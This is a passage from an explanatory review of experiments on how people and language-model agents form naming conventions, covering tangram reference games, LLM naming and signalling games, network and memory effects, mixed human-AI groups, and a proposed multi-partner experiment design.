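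Practice could explain part of this, since someone who got better at describing tangrams would also open with shorter descriptions each time. The researchers' best evidence against this explanation is that each group converged on names that differed from those of other groups.

In online games run by Boyce and colleagues, one director addressed between one and five matchers at once. Smaller groups, and groups that could communicate more freely, converged more strongly on group-specific names. Large groups with little opportunity for feedback had trouble doing so.

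In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues report that people and vision-language models who weren't in a game can often interpret the names it produced. So if a newcomer understands "skater", that is weaker evidence of a convention than if the newcomer, as director, chooses it over other names that would have worked.

### Agreeing on a letter

Most experiments with populations of language models use a naming game, in which two agents each choose a label and score if they choose the same one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 copies of one model, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama. A program paired agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 otherwise. The prompt listed the agent's last five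 interactions but didn't mention a wider group. With all four models, the whole group came to use one letter, and groups of up to 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no clear preference on their first move. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents responded to mixed experiences in a game with only two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, chose M next 85% of the time. When it had played Q and then M, again without a match, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this build up as agents interact.

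With tangrams, too, asking a model to name each figure in separate sessions would miss a preference that appears only after some interaction. Such a preference could lead two communities of the same model to the same name without any contact between them. On O'Connor's view, that would make the name less conventional.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a group held to its letter by adding agents that always chose the other letter. Depending on the model and the letter, these agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to overturn the agreement. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of the two letters without any such additions. On Lewis's definition, that letter was a poor candidate for a convention, since agents gave it up while everyone else was still conforming.

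The naming game differs from describing a figure in several ways:

- The label doesn't refer to anything. There is no target to identify, and any letter will do as long as both agents choose it.
- Success consists of producing the same label. A director and matcher can succeed without ever saying the same word, and can fail even if both say "skater".
- One label is enough for the whole group, whereas tangram players need a different name for each figure.
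- There is no long description to shorten, and the agents don't need to see anything.

The prompts also recorded what each partner chose without identifying the partner, so an agent couldn't form separate beliefs about its partners. The game effectively imposes complete pooling and therefore can't show whether models would form pacts with particular partners.

### Who meets whom, and what they remember

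In these groups, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, instead gave each of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents three fixed neighbours. They compared eight networks, four well connected and four more clustered, and varied whether agents remembered their last two, five or ten interactions.

| Network | Memory | Matches at the end | Interactions until the number of letters settled |
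|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Well connected | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The clustered networks with a long memory settled fastest, but neighbours reinforced each other's choices, and different parts of a network settled on different letters. Agents that linked these parts succeeded least often. Partners can therefore succeed often even when the group has no shared convention, so a network experiment with tangrams should also report agreement between agents that aren't partners.

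Longer memory left more letters in use in both kinds of network, probably because agents held on to outdated choices. Having no memory was even worse. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) ran groups of ten small and medium-sized models with made-up labels. When agents met at random, none of the 45 runs without a record of past interactions ended in agreement. With a record, every group agreed at some point, but not all stayed in agreement. The Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters each ended in agreement in all 18 runs, but the 14-billion version did so in only 6.

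Saab and Abdallah also tried pairing only agents with similar preferences, in groups that mixed four models. With a record, 21 of 126 runs ended in agreement, compared with 78 of 126 when the program made the same number of pairs at random. Part of the difference arose because the similarity rule left some agents unpaired for long stretches. Some mixed groups stayed divided even when different models met often, although copies of any one model could reach agreement with each other.

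### Notes and codes

A signalling game is closer to the director and matcher game because the message has to identify something. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.4-mini played 200 rounds. In each round, the sender saw one target, such as a small red circle, and sent a short string of letters with no set meaning. The receiver chose among four of the eight possible objects, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Both then learned the answer.

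Each agent's prompt contained the last 20 references. In one condition, each agent also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which it rewrote after every reference. Messages were two letters long and used a five-letter alphabet, so 25 were possible. Over the last 50 references, pairs with notebooks succeeded 86.7% of the time and pairs without them 74.7%. Results also varied less with notebooks, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points compared with 7.6 without them.

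This fits the idea that notes help preserve a code, since each object comes up only two or three times in 20 references. But each average comes from three runs, and the advantage depended on the number of messages. With 27 possible messages, notebooks made almost no difference (65% and 66%), and with eight, pairs with and without notebooks both averaged 54%. Notebooks also had a drawback, because senders using them sometimes reassigned an old message to a new object, which undid what the receiver had learned.

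The instructions told senders to "develop consistent signal-to-object conventions" and to reuse their codes, so the study doesn't show that models would form conventions unprompted. It is more useful for thinking about memory. In a tangram game where players keep only short notes, experimenters would need to check that players don't reassign the names they gave the figures.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya, 2026) used two different models as players so that their code would not depend on shared weights. Another program rewrote each player's prompt after scored games. In successful runs, the players could communicate about objects they had never discussed, even after the researchers removed the recent history. The prompts contained the code in plain text, so an experimenter could give one to a third model and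 test whether it could join in.

### AI agents in human groups

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a real tangram with groups of 24, made up of people and copies of Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In each of 40 rounds, the program paired the players at random, and each partner described the same tangram in a sentence. They earned more if a language model rated their sentences as similar. Players didn't know who their partner was.

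| Share of AI agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a larger share disrupts agreement, and a large majority restores it around the agents' way of describing the figure. When agents made up 33.3% or more of the group, people moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs. The group with 12.5% agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 75% used words like "triangle" and "square". People in the 75% group were also less satisfied with the final description.

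The change in wording matches what happened when people played tangram games with GPT-5. The rise and fall in agreement is much less certain because, judging by the numbers of participants, each condition seems to have had one group. The statistical tests treat people in a group as independent, although they had influenced each other for 40 rounds. When the researchers ran another group with 33.3% agents and a weaker model, similarity was 0.725, higher than in the all-human group.

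The game also didn't require anyone to identify a figure. Every tangram consists of five triangles, a square and a parallelogram, so two players who both wrote "a shape made of triangles and a square" would score well, even though that description wouldn't help a matcher choose among twelve tangrams. The study had no group made up entirely of models either.

### A network game for models

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a director and matcher game in which language models play with a series of partners they can tell apart.

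| Study | Who plays | What counts as success | Can players tell partners apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | People | Picking the right tangram | Yes |
| Ashery and colleagues | Models | Choosing the same letter | No |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Models | Choosing the same letter | No |
| Saab and Abdallah | Models | Choosing the same label | No |
| Talebirad and colleagues | Models | Picking the right object | Only one partner |
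| Chen and colleagues | People and models | Writing similar descriptions | No |

Such an experiment could use communities of eight agents. Each pair goes through the same tangrams four times, swapping roles after each pass, and each agent's record shows which partner said what. The pairs are:

1. 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8;
2. 1 and 3, 2 and 4, 5 and 7, 6 and 8;
3. 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8.

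By the end of the third stage, a name that any agent introduced in the first stage could have reached all eight agents, although each has met only three others. The experimenter then saves the records and runs the fourth stage twice from that point. In one version, agents meet a stranger from their own community (1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, 4 and 5). In the other, they meet a stranger from a different community that used the same model and figures. In both versions, agents learn from the prompt only that their partner is new to them and has played before.

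The main measure is whether two agents that have never played together would use the same name for a figure. It compares the first description each gives as director, before seeing any of the other's. Agreement between such agents from different communities shows how much comes from the model itself, including preferences that only appear during interaction. Any agreement beyond that level between such agents from the same community must have spread through the network.

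| What the models do | First description for each new partner | Success just after a change | Agreement between strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool partly | Long at first, then shorter with each partner | High | Higher within a community |
| Treat all partners as one | Short after the first partner | Drops until names have spread | Higher within a community |
| Start again with each partner | Equally long every time | High | Same within and between communities |
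| Use names they would have used anyway | Much the same throughout | High | High both within and between communities |

As with a single change of partner, the game needs directors that shorten their descriptions, but they should not be under instructions to be brief when partners change.

Two extra conditions would show what complete pooling and no pooling look like in practice. Removing the partners' labels from the record would impose complete pooling, and deleting the record at each change of partner would prevent pooling. Each condition needs many communities, and the analysis should count each community as one case because its members influence each other.
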